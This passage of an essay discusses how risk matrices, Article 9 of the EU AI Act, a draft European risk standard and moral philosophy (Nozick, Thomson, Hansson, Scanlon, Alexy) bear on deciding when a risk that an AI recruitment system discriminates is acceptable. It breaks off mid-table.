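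Another defence is that safety standards such as ISO 14971 don't require multiplying probability by severity, so a company can rate the cells by some other rule. The invented infusion pump matrix in the previous section breaks Cox's full set of conditions. Under those conditions, the whole bottom row would be green, which would class a sufficiently improbable death as "insignificant". The pump company might want to investigate every possible death, whatever the expected loss, and Cox's theorem doesn't show that this policy is mistaken.

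This answers only part of the criticism. Risk B in the first example is almost twice as severe as risk A and only slightly less likely, so it is hard to think of a sensible policy that would put A first. The matrix does so only because of where its category boundaries fall. Many organisations, including the Melbourne water authorities, also do multiply.

Matrices can be more rigorous when numbers are available. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes how to issue multi-level hazard warnings from probabilistic forecasts and gives a consistent method to evaluate the warnings.

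### What better data would cure

Better data would help with several of these defects. With good accident records, analysts could estimate probabilities instead of guessing them, and check whether the more severe harms are rarer. They could then narrow the categories, or drop them and rank risks by expected loss. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods.

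Data might not settle disagreements between raters. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that people's ratings of public leisure activities remained widely scattered even after long reflection. They attributed the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, among other social and psychological factors.

More data would not provide a unit for measuring severity either. The blood study had good figures for how often donors carried each infection, but the researchers had to assign the severity scores themselves, giving HIV 100,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus, which most adults carry, 100. Because 90% of donors had Epstein-Barr and only about one in a million had HIV, the calculated expected harm from Epstein-Barr was 900 times as large. Better records could correct the frequencies, but the claim that HIV is 1,000 times as bad would remain a judgement.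 Doctors could at least inform that judgement by counting deaths and years of illness.

Without any such quantity, the other defects get worse and are harder to find. A category containing both $20 million and $50 billion is obviously too wide. If the categories are only "minor", "serious" and "severe", nobody can say how wide they are or show that the matrix has ranked two risks in the wrong order by expected loss.

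Severity scores such as 1, 2 and 3 form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the harms but not the distances between them. Krisper notes that multiplication is not defined on such a scale. He criticises the 1-to-10 severity scale in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for putting annoyances, failures of secondary and primary functions, and safety failures in a single order.

Suppose the provider of a recruitment system gives distress a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 4, and gives losing a job opportunity a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 2. Multiplying the scores makes distress the larger risk, by 8 to 6. If the provider raises the severity of a lost opportunity from 3 to 5, the harms keep the same order of severity, but the lost opportunity becomes the larger risk, by 10 to 8. An oil company could decide which severity scores to use by looking up what each loss would cost,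 but the provider has no such figures for these harms.

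## What do AI laws and standards require when the risk is to a right?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a recruitment system to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before selling the system, even without figures for how bad a lost job opportunity is. The article prescribes a procedure but sets no limit on acceptable risk. The draft European standard for carrying out the procedure also leaves the limit to providers, and lawyers disagree about whether providers may take cost into account.

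### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9, which the AI Act Explorer reproduces in full, has ten paragraphs. The first two require the provider of a high-risk system to set up a documented risk management process and keep it running throughout the system's life. The process has four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
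2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

For the recruitment system, the first step should identify the risk that it gives mothers lower scores for gaps in their employment. The second should also cover the risk that an employer uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss. The third might reveal, a year later, that applicants over 55 rarely reach the shortlist.

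Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The article therefore does not cover the risk that an employer ignores the scores and rejects women anyway. Taken literally, the paragraph could also exclude a bias that nobody knows how to reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. But a provider can nearly always warn its customers about a bias, so the paragraph probably excludes fewer risks than a literal reading suggests.

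Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how its measures affect one another and to achieve "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. For example, the provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority, but collecting that data creates a privacy risk.

Under the acceptability test in paragraph 5, the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable", but the paragraph doesn't specify who makes that judgment. It lists measures in the order engineers usually follow: design, then controls, then information and, where appropriate, training for customers.

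Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is the closest Article 9 comes to requiring a number. For example, the provider might decide in advance how far the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women may differ. But the article doesn't set the number or explain how passing a test relates to whether the risk is acceptable, and a system could meet its accuracy threshold while still treating one group badly.

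The last two paragraphs require the provider to consider effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, and allow companies that already manage risk under other EU laws to combine the procedures. None of the ten paragraphs mentions weighing a system's benefits against its risks.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission proposed the first version of Article 9 in April 2021. It already required providers to judge residual risks acceptable, but several of its other requirements were stricter than those in the final Act.

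| | Commission proposal (2021) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Risks that must be acceptable | "Any" residual risk | The "relevant" residual risk |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Type of measure | "Suitable" | "Appropriate and targeted" |

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) points out that the proposed Act closely followed the EU's medical device law but left out the condition that reducing a risk must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio. The omission suggested that an AI provider would have to keep reducing a risk even if the system became less useful.

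The European Parliament wanted an explicit test of reasonableness in paragraph 5, the acceptability clause. The negotiators added "reasonably" to the paragraphs on which risks to identify and which are covered, but not to that clause.

The new wording is not clearly more lenient about cost, because a correction that would cost more than the product earns may still be technically feasible. Some lawyers nevertheless conclude that the legislators abandoned the "as far as possible" principle. They think the reference to technical feasibility only means that providers should deal with risks when they design a system, and that the real standard is whatever "acceptable" means.

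### May a provider count the cost?

Suppose the recruitment system unfairly marks down 1,000 women a year, and the provider could add four measures one after another. All the figures below are invented, including the value of €1,000 for each woman the system no longer marks down.

| Measure | Cost per year | Women helped | Value of benefit | Benefit exceeds cost? | Required under ALARP? | Technically feasible? |
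|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore employment gaps | €20,000 | 600 | €600,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain on better data | €200,000 | 300 | €300,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test each update by industry | €160,000 | 80 | €80,000 | No | Probably | Yes |
| Build a model for each employer | €8 million | 15 | €15,000 | No | No | Yes |

A provider that only compares costs with benefits will stop after the second measure, and the system will still mark down 100 women a year. ALARP would probably also require the third measure, since its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and that would reduce the number to 20. If only technical feasibility matters, the provider must take all four measures. The system will still mark down five women a year, and the provider must still decide whether that is acceptable.

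Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued before the final negotiations that a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost would be unworkable. Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" as something like ALARP, and the European edition of the standard then ruled out "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies kept considering cost but had a reason to hide that they did.

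They preferred Parliament's test of reasonableness, which has a long history in negligence law and requires a company to explain why it stopped reducing a risk where it did. They also wanted guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The device episode is good evidence that the strict rule caused confusion, but it doesn't show that patients were less safe under it. A reasonableness test is also transparent only to the extent that companies have to disclose their reasons, and Article 9 requires a provider to document its process but not to publish the result.

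Since the Act passed, other lawyers have gone further and interpreted Article 9 using the economics of accidents. They argue that a provider must take a further precaution only if it prevents more harm, measured in money, than it costs. They rely mainly on the Act's purposes, which include supporting innovation as well as protecting rights, and argue that a stricter duty would waste money and keep useful systems off the market. Under their interpretation, the provider would then weigh the remaining risk against the system's usefulness to society, so a system for diagnosing disease could carry more risk than one for awarding staff bonuses.

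Supporters of this economic reading accept that nobody can put a price on every interference with a right, and propose a hybrid method. The provider would measure the harms it can, using several metrics chosen beforehand so that it cannot pick the most favourable one afterwards. It would describe the other harms in words, and its senior management would make the final decision and record the reasons.

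They would also have courts apply the business judgment rule from company law, under which judges don't second-guess directors who acted in good faith and on adequate information, even if the decision turned out badly. Extending the rule to AI is meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a harm was once it has happened. But directors take risks with the money of shareholders, who chose to invest and can usually sell, whereas rejected applicants didn't choose to take the risk. The rule's advocates concede that it wasn't designed for duties to outsiders, though they think the problem of hindsight is the same. Good faith is also no defence to a claim of indirect discrimination under EU law, so a provider could pass this review while its customers lost in court.

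The text of Article 9 gives the economic reading mixed support. "Acceptable" is broad enough to include cost, and paragraph 4 calls for balance. But Parliament proposed including reasonableness in the acceptability clause, and the negotiators left it out, though they used the word elsewhere in the article. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, treats the duty as a form of ALARP. This would be a sensible compromise, but the article mentions neither reasonable practicability nor gross disproportion.

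In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) finds that the Act considers the risks of AI systems but not their benefits. This is evidence against the economic reading as a description of the law. But Ebers regards the omission as a fault, and wants regulators and standards bodies to apply the Act in a way that balances risk reduction against its costs. The disagreement is therefore much more about whether the Act already allows this balance than about whether it should.

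Even if the legal question were settled, it would still be unclear whether €1,000 is the right value for each woman's fair treatment. If the provider used €500, the second measure would fail the cost-benefit test, and if it used €2,500, the third would pass. The Act provides no such value, so a provider allowed to compare costs and benefits could largely determine the result by its choice of figure.

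### Combining Article 9 with device risk management

Makers of AI systems that are also medical devices already manage risk under ISO 14971. Article 9(10) lets them include Article 9's requirements in that process instead of running a second one, although the two sets of rules are only partly compatible.

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump adds a model that recommends painkiller doses, and the model underestimates Black patients' pain. Untreated pain arguably damages health, so the ISO process covers it. Unequal treatment is a separate risk to a fundamental right, and the ISO definition of harm leaves it out. The company therefore has to add unequal treatment to the list of risks and write a criterion for it.

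The company can't assume that the same justification will work for both risks. Device law allows it to accept a risk of injury if the medical benefits are greater, but Article 9 has no such provision. A pump might help most patients while giving a minority worse care, and the company's file would not show this if it recorded only the average benefit and the average risk.

Ebers gives another example, in which some models that nobody can explain diagnose more accurately than models that doctors can follow. Under device law, a manufacturer can treat this opacity as an acceptable risk if it shows that the benefits outweigh it. According to Ebers, it is unclear whether the AI Act, which can apply to the same device, allows the same trade-off. Until a court or regulator settles this, a cautious manufacturer would explain separately why it couldn't reduce the opacity further.

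### The draft European standard

The draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm. Like ISO 14971, it requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The European draft is also structured like ISO 14971. The provider needs a policy on how to set criteria, criteria for individual residual risks, separate criteria for the overall residual risk, a plan and a file of records. ISO 14971 has a clause on benefit-risk analysis, but no heading in the European draft mentions benefits. The headings fit Ebers's description of the Act better than the economic reading, though the text under them could still give benefits a role.

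An annex on fundamental rights includes about three pages on "Establishing risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences", and another annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

The draft relies too much on the word "objective". It defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something. Such data could establish that a recruitment system marks down 100 women a year, but not that 100 is too many. A criterion can be objective in the weaker sense that the provider writes it down beforehand and an outsider can check whether the system meets it.

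The draft defines harm so broadly that it covers even a bank's lawful fraud check, so a criterion of "no harm" would rule out almost any system that uses personal data. Limiting the number of interferences with a right would not help much, because the limit would treat the fraud check and an illegal search for pregnant customers alike. The criteria have to distinguish interferences that the law permits from those it doesn't, so the engineers need legal advice before they set them.

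If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But the standard specifies no levels, so the provider would have chosen its own limit, and following the standard would be weak evidence that the limit is right. Article 82 of the Act also allows national authorities to demand action on a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. They could therefore reject the provider's judgement, but perhaps only after the system has been ranking applicants for years.

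### Timetable

The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the consultation on the German and English edition of *AI Risk Management* ran from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027.

A standard can still be adopted after an unfavourable vote on its draft, as happened with a related draft on quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that this draft drew 1,288 comments and failed to get enough support from the national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

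CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft that receives a favourable vote at this stage can skip the final vote. Comments then have to wait for the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use the measure here, providers may start work with guidance on fundamental rights that reviewers have already criticised.

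Article 9 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates instead (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. If the standard appears on time, the recruitment provider will have about eight months to put it into practice.

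### Who hears about the risk

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are, and what measures will address them.

If the organisation can't bring a high risk down, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six. It can also ban the processing. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities gave examples of residual risks that are too high, including the risk of consequences that people may be unable to overcome, such as losing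 their job.

The GDPR doesn't define exactly how much risk is too much either, but an organisation with a high residual risk has to consult the data protection authority. Article 9 of the AI Act has no equivalent step, so a provider that is unsure whether its residual risk is acceptable decides for itself. The weakness of the GDPR procedure is that the organisation rates its own risk, so one that settles on "medium" never has to consult the authority.

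Article 27 of the AI Act also requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out an assessment. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but don't need its approval.

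The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must therefore do the assessment, but a private employer that uses it to rank job applicants need not, unless it provides public services. Article 27 doesn't require deployers to judge whether the risks they describe are acceptable. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes criteria for the assessment method and the main elements of a model template.

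In the United States, the best-known guidance is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST expects laws and social norms to influence this tolerance, and advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that is causing severe harm.

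NIST's definition makes most sense when an organisation risks its own money. An employer's readiness to bear risk is a poor guide to how much discrimination its applicants should have to tolerate. The European draft avoids this problem in principle, because it excludes risks to the organisation and defines acceptable risk by the "current values of society". But the provider still has to work out what those values imply for a particular system.

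## Can it be right to accept a risk of violating someone's rights?

A provider that sets a limit on the risk of discrimination is deciding, in effect, how often its system may discriminate. Many lawyers and philosophers object to this in principle, however low the limit. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A right rules out certain ways of treating a person, however much other people would gain.
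2. A risk acceptability criterion permits that treatment as long as it is rare enough.
3. Therefore no such criterion is legitimate.

The argument treats rights as constraints on how people may pursue their goals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent a larger number of violations elsewhere, though he left room for an exception to avert a catastrophe. Similarly, under EU sex discrimination law, an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can't justify it by showing that male staff bring in more money.

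Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, make a legal version of the argument about the GDPR, which also requires organisations to assess risks to rights. They call rights "moral boundary markers" and hold that any unjustified interference with one is by definition a serious moral wrong. Risk assessment grew out of statistics about tangible harm, such as how many fish a chemical will kill in a lake, and applying it to rights suggests that violations come in degrees. Yeung and Bygrave accept that some violations are more culpable than others, affect more people or go further, as reading five years of diaries goes further than reading one private letter. But they deny that violations can therefore be ranked on a simple scale from trivial to serious.

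An expert from the digital rights network EDRi made a similar point, telling Stockreiter (2025) that a rights-based approach requires strict observance whatever the level of risk. *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) takes a more favourable view of risk assessment, arguing that it can move organisations away from box-ticking and towards real protection of rights if they and their regulators handle it properly. That may be true, but it is a claim about results and doesn't answer an objection of principle.

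The argument has two weak points. First, it overlooks that some interferences with a right don't violate it. The draft European standard counts even lawful interferences as harm, and setting a limit on lawful interferences doesn't permit anything that a right forbids.

The other weak point is the word "permits". A city that raises a speed limit from 30 to 50 km/h knows that more pedestrians will probably die. It permits people to drive at 50, but it doesn't permit them to kill anyone, and a careless driver who hits a pedestrian is still liable. A criterion could likewise permit a provider to sell a system that might discriminate without permitting the discrimination, and a woman whom the system wrongly rejected would still have a claim.

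This distinction is less reassuring when a system affects many people. If each of 100,000 women has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unlawfully rejected, about 100 of them will be. The provider knows this will happen but doesn't know to whom.

### If every risk were forbidden

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses this case to show why many philosophers believe in a right against risk as well as a right against harm. The man has surely violated the neighbour's rights without hurting him. A bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and no amount of enjoyment could justify what he did.

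If people have a right against every risk of harm, almost everything is forbidden. Making toast creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills the people next door. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of driving a car in a town where other people live, and concludes that a strict right against risk would make human society impossible. Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation itself.

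A ban on all risk of discrimination would run into the same difficulty. Because any recruiter might be prejudiced without knowing it, the ban would rule out human recruiters as well as every recruitment system, leaving employers to hire by lottery or not at all.

The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished what a person does from whether they are at fault. In her 1980s essay "Imposing Risks", she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. Critics have replied that these claims cannot both be true.

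Thomson (1990) describes a man who comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening. Through coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this badly burns his neighbour. Thomson concludes that the man infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he is not at fault. On this view, a provider could wrong an applicant even if it had tested its system as well as anyone could. Meeting a risk criterion might help to show that the provider was not to blame, but it couldn't show that the applicant had no complaint.

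### Probability thresholds

The obvious solution, giving people a right only against risks above a certain probability, seems to permit too much. Smith imagines a man who picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. With six chambers, the probability of death is 1 in 600,000, so a threshold of 1 in 500,000 would allow it. Yet it seems that a bystander would be justified in stopping him by force. Adding revolvers lowers the probability but never makes the game as innocent as an everyday activity like making toast.

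It is also hard to justify where to set the threshold. Nozick considered lowering it for more severe harms, so that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm is above a fixed value. But people who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. They set no minimum for harms that are certain, so they have no basis for setting one for harms that are only probable. Similarly, discrimination law makes it unlawful to reject a woman because of her sex, even if the job lasts one afternoon. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that a threshold is implausible if it takes no account of benefits. For example, an ambulance driver may take risks that a pizza courier may not.

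A threshold for the risk to each person can also encourage people to spread risks over more people. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1 in a million chance of harming each of a million people. If the threshold lies between these figures, only using the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. A provider could exploit the threshold in the same way by selling a system to more employers, since this can make it more likely that someone is discriminated against without changing the probability for each applicant.

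McCarthy himself dropped the threshold. He thinks that every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. If someone who suddenly falls ill takes your medicine because there is no time to ask, they infringe your right but act permissibly. McCarthy's view handles the river case correctly, because that case infringes a million people's rights and the pond case only one person's. But it also implies that wanting toast is enough to justify infringing the neighbours' rights, and critics object that this gives rights too little weight.

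Smith keeps the threshold but measures an outcome's risk by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need, rather than by its probability. If the toaster killed a neighbour, people would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring or the fire alarm. If the man with the revolver killed someone, there would be nothing further to explain, however many revolvers he had to choose from. On this account, the game is therefore high-risk no matter how low the probability of a death.

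Smith's account distinguishes between two recruitment systems with the same error rate. One occasionally loses an application because of a rare hardware fault. The other has learned from a company that seldom hired mothers, and it gives some mothers lower scores. Those lower scores need no special explanation, so on this account they count as a high risk even if they are rare. This fits the common view that a built-in bias is worse than a random error.

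However, the result depends on how one describes the provider's action. It may be surprising that a mother was marked down if the system is described as "a recruitment system", but not if it is described as "a system trained on that company's records". Smith acknowledges that harder cases would need a principle for choosing the description. A provider that never examined its training data might sincerely choose the more flattering description.

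### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when something overrides it. He rejects the usual rule of risk analysis, that the total benefits must exceed the total risks, because it allows a company to endanger one person for the benefit of another. A rule that the person at risk must always gain more than she loses would be too strict, because it would forbid strangers from putting her at risk by driving when their driving is of no use to her. He therefore considers the whole arrangement, in which other people may expose her to the risks of traffic if she may do the same to them and everyone is better off as a result.

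The exchange can involve different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, and buy the products of a factory that pollutes another town. But an arrangement could benefit everyone and still be unfair, for example if one class of workers did all the dangerous jobs and gained only slightly. Hansson therefore accepts a risk only if it is part of a fair, society-wide system of risk-taking that also benefits the person at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents this idea as part of a solution, and suggests that the system might have to eliminate or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

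Hansson's later method, in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), sorts the people involved into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles. A driver has all three, which is why driving is fairly easy to justify. With a recruitment system, the applicants bear the risk, the employer gets most of the benefit, and the provider and employer decide. Applicants also benefit if the system is fairer than the recruiters it replaces, but the provider would have to show this for those most at risk. Hansson admits that his criterion needs more detail before anyone can apply it. Its main practical value is that it requires the provider to justify exposing each applicant to the risk, as well as showing that the risk is worth taking overall.

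### Complaints before and after the fact

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers another way to take each person seriously. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, one compares the complaints that individuals would have under each principle, without adding up different people's complaints.

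Scanlon's followers disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after the harm occurs. Beforehand, everyone faces only a chance of harm, so one discounts each complaint by the probability of harm. Afterward, the complaints of those harmed count in full. The choice can reverse the result, as in this invented example, where an employer considers replacing its recruiters with software and every wrongful rejection is equally bad.

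| Group | Applicants | Wrongly rejected by recruiters | Wrongly rejected by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 80 (8%) |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 270 (3%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 125 (1.25%) |

Before any applicants are assessed, using the software raises each mother's chance of wrongful rejection by 5 percentage points. Keeping the recruiters would leave everyone else's chance 2.5 points higher than it would be with the software. The mothers have the stronger complaint, so the employer should not use the software, even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the recruiters.

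Someone loses a job opportunity under either option, and judged after the fact, each of these people has an equally strong complaint. Scanlon allows equally strong complaints to be settled by counting the people who have them, which would favour the software.

Scanlon's book judged risks after the fact, by the complaints of the people harmed. This approach seems to forbid too much, including flying, because planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and no passenger's reason for flying is as strong as the complaint of someone killed. Scanlon replied that people can reasonably demand only that others take enough care, and that the probability of harm helps determine how much care is enough.

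The view from before the fact avoids this problem, but Smith points out that it can't distinguish the game with 100,000 revolvers from making toast, because it discounts both complaints almost to nothing. It also depends on what people know about themselves. For an applicant who didn't know whether she was a mother, the software would lower the chance of wrongful rejection from 3% to 1.25%, so she would welcome it. In reality, mothers know they are mothers. For discrimination, it therefore makes sense to compare the risks faced by legally protected groups, not just the average risk.

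### Whether risk itself limits autonomy

Most of these philosophers think a risk matters because of what it may lead to, but the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it also matters in itself. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who happens to miss them all is unhurt, but the trapper has still taken away her option of crossing safely. This limits her autonomy, whether or not she knows it.

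Under this view, a biased recruitment system wrongs women who apply to the employer even if it happens to rank them correctly, because it takes away their option of getting a fair hearing for that job. A provider would have to count everyone exposed to the bias, not only those who lost a job through it.

One might object that a woman who never learns of the bias makes the same choices she would have made anyway. Oberdiek can reply that autonomy depends on the options people have, not only on the ones they notice. A more serious limitation is that the theory explains why risks need a justification but doesn't set a threshold for accepting them, and even using a toaster removes perfectly safe options. Smith observes that treating risk as a harm requires restating the puzzles about toast and revolvers but doesn't immediately solve them.

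Oberdiek also disagrees with Thomson about which facts matter. According to a review in Jotwell, he judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have had after taking reasonable care to investigate. This is a better basis for a criterion that a provider must apply before selling a system, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on unpredictable coincidences. Under this standard, a provider that could have tested for bias but chose not to is still judged by what the test would probably have shown.

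### When consent or compensation is enough

Consent is the simplest justification for a risk. As Thomson explains, people who agree to something give up their claim against it. A patient who agrees to an operation can't complain merely that the surgeon exposed her to its known risks. But if every risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed, any resident could stop all the others from driving. Hansson expects that such a requirement would lead to a "society of stalemates".

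Job applicants may tick a box agreeing to automated ranking. Their agreement means little if most employers use similar systems, because refusing would rule them out of most jobs. They also can't agree to a risk that nobody has described to them, and the provider may not have measured how the system treats people like them.

Nozick thought compensation could sometimes justify a risk, when getting everyone's consent beforehand would be impossible or very costly and the activity was valuable enough. But he gave several reasons for not letting people do whatever they like as long as they pay afterwards. Such a system would use people as means to others' ends, and some injuries may be beyond compensation. People would also live in fear. Someone told that his arm may be broken will be afraid even if he is promised $500 more than full compensation. Nozick noted that people can fear humiliation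 and disgrace in the same way.

For a risky activity, he listed three possible rules:

- Forbid it, even if nobody is harmed.
- Allow it if the person responsible compensates those who are harmed.
- Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

Compensating only those who are harmed requires knowing who they are. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that raises the number of leukaemia cases among 1,000 people from 10 to 15. Statistics can show that it caused about five cases, but not which five. Suppose a recruitment system raises the number of wrongful rejections among 1,000 women from 10 to 15. None of the 15 could prove that she was rejected because of the system rather than the ordinary unreliability of recruitment. The Court of Justice's rule that people must show actual damage to claim compensation under the GDPR would create a similar difficulty.

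Compensating everyone exposed would avoid this problem. If a lost opportunity is worth €10,000, the five extra rejections cost €50,000, or €50 for each of the 1,000 women. But this looks like a fee for permission to discriminate, and the provider could pay it indefinitely. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers a view under which any infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate. This view is more plausible if the infringement was justified. Compensation can settle what the provider owes for a justified risk, but it is a poor reason to think the risk is justified.

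### The proportionality test

Courts have a more developed method, the proportionality test, for deciding when someone may interfere with a right. It is the law's counterpart to the benefit-risk analysis of medical devices, and it forms part of Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which sets the conditions for limiting a right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, explains the test in *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) and *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019).

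Suppose a city wants a model to search residents' welfare and energy records and select households for fraud inspections. A court would ask the following questions.

1. **Is there a legal basis?** A law must authorise the searches, and residents must be able to find it and foresee how it will affect them.
2. **Does the measure respect the essence of the right?** It must leave the core of residents' privacy intact.
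3. **Is the aim legitimate?** Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but driving unpopular residents out of the city is not.
4. **Is the measure suitable?** The model must be capable of helping to find fraud. The EDPS says that this is often easy to satisfy.
5. **Is it necessary?** The city must not be able to achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way, for example by searching welfare records alone.
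6. **Is it proportionate in the strict sense?** The importance of preventing fraud must be in proportion to the seriousness of the intrusion, after taking account of safeguards such as deleting the data quickly.

A measure is lawful only if it passes all of these tests, and only the last involves weighing. The necessity test works much like the engineers' duty to reduce risk before accepting it. The legitimate-aim test has no close equivalent in a cost-benefit calculation, which normally counts every benefit. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a customer's wish not to deal with an employee wearing a headscarf could not count as a genuine requirement of the job.

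Assessing whether a risk to people's rights is acceptable usually produces a condition rather than a numerical limit. For example, the European Commission proposed letting police forces automatically search each other's DNA profiles and facial images when investigating any crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advised limiting the searches to individual investigations of serious crimes. It did not base this advice on an estimate of how many innocent people the searches would affect.

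The test is an imperfect model for AI providers. It was designed for governments, which need a law to justify what they do, and a company selling recruitment software usually has no such law. Courts also tend to apply it to interferences that are certain to happen. The city's searches will intrude on residents' privacy, whereas the provider wants to know what to do about discrimination that might occur.

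### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to make the final, weighing stage more precise. His weight formula, which he developed in the early 2000s, divides the case for the right by the case for interfering with it:

Weight of the right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how serious the interference is, and I₂ is how important the benefit is in this case. Alexy scores both as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). W₁ and W₂ are how important the right and the competing aim are in general. R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the premises on each side are, scored as 1 (certain), 1/2 (plausible) or 1/4 (not evidently false). The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the benefit prevails if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature.

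The table shows a serious interference and a moderate benefit. The general weights are equal, so they cancel out.

| Premises | Right | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on both sides | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2: the right prevails |
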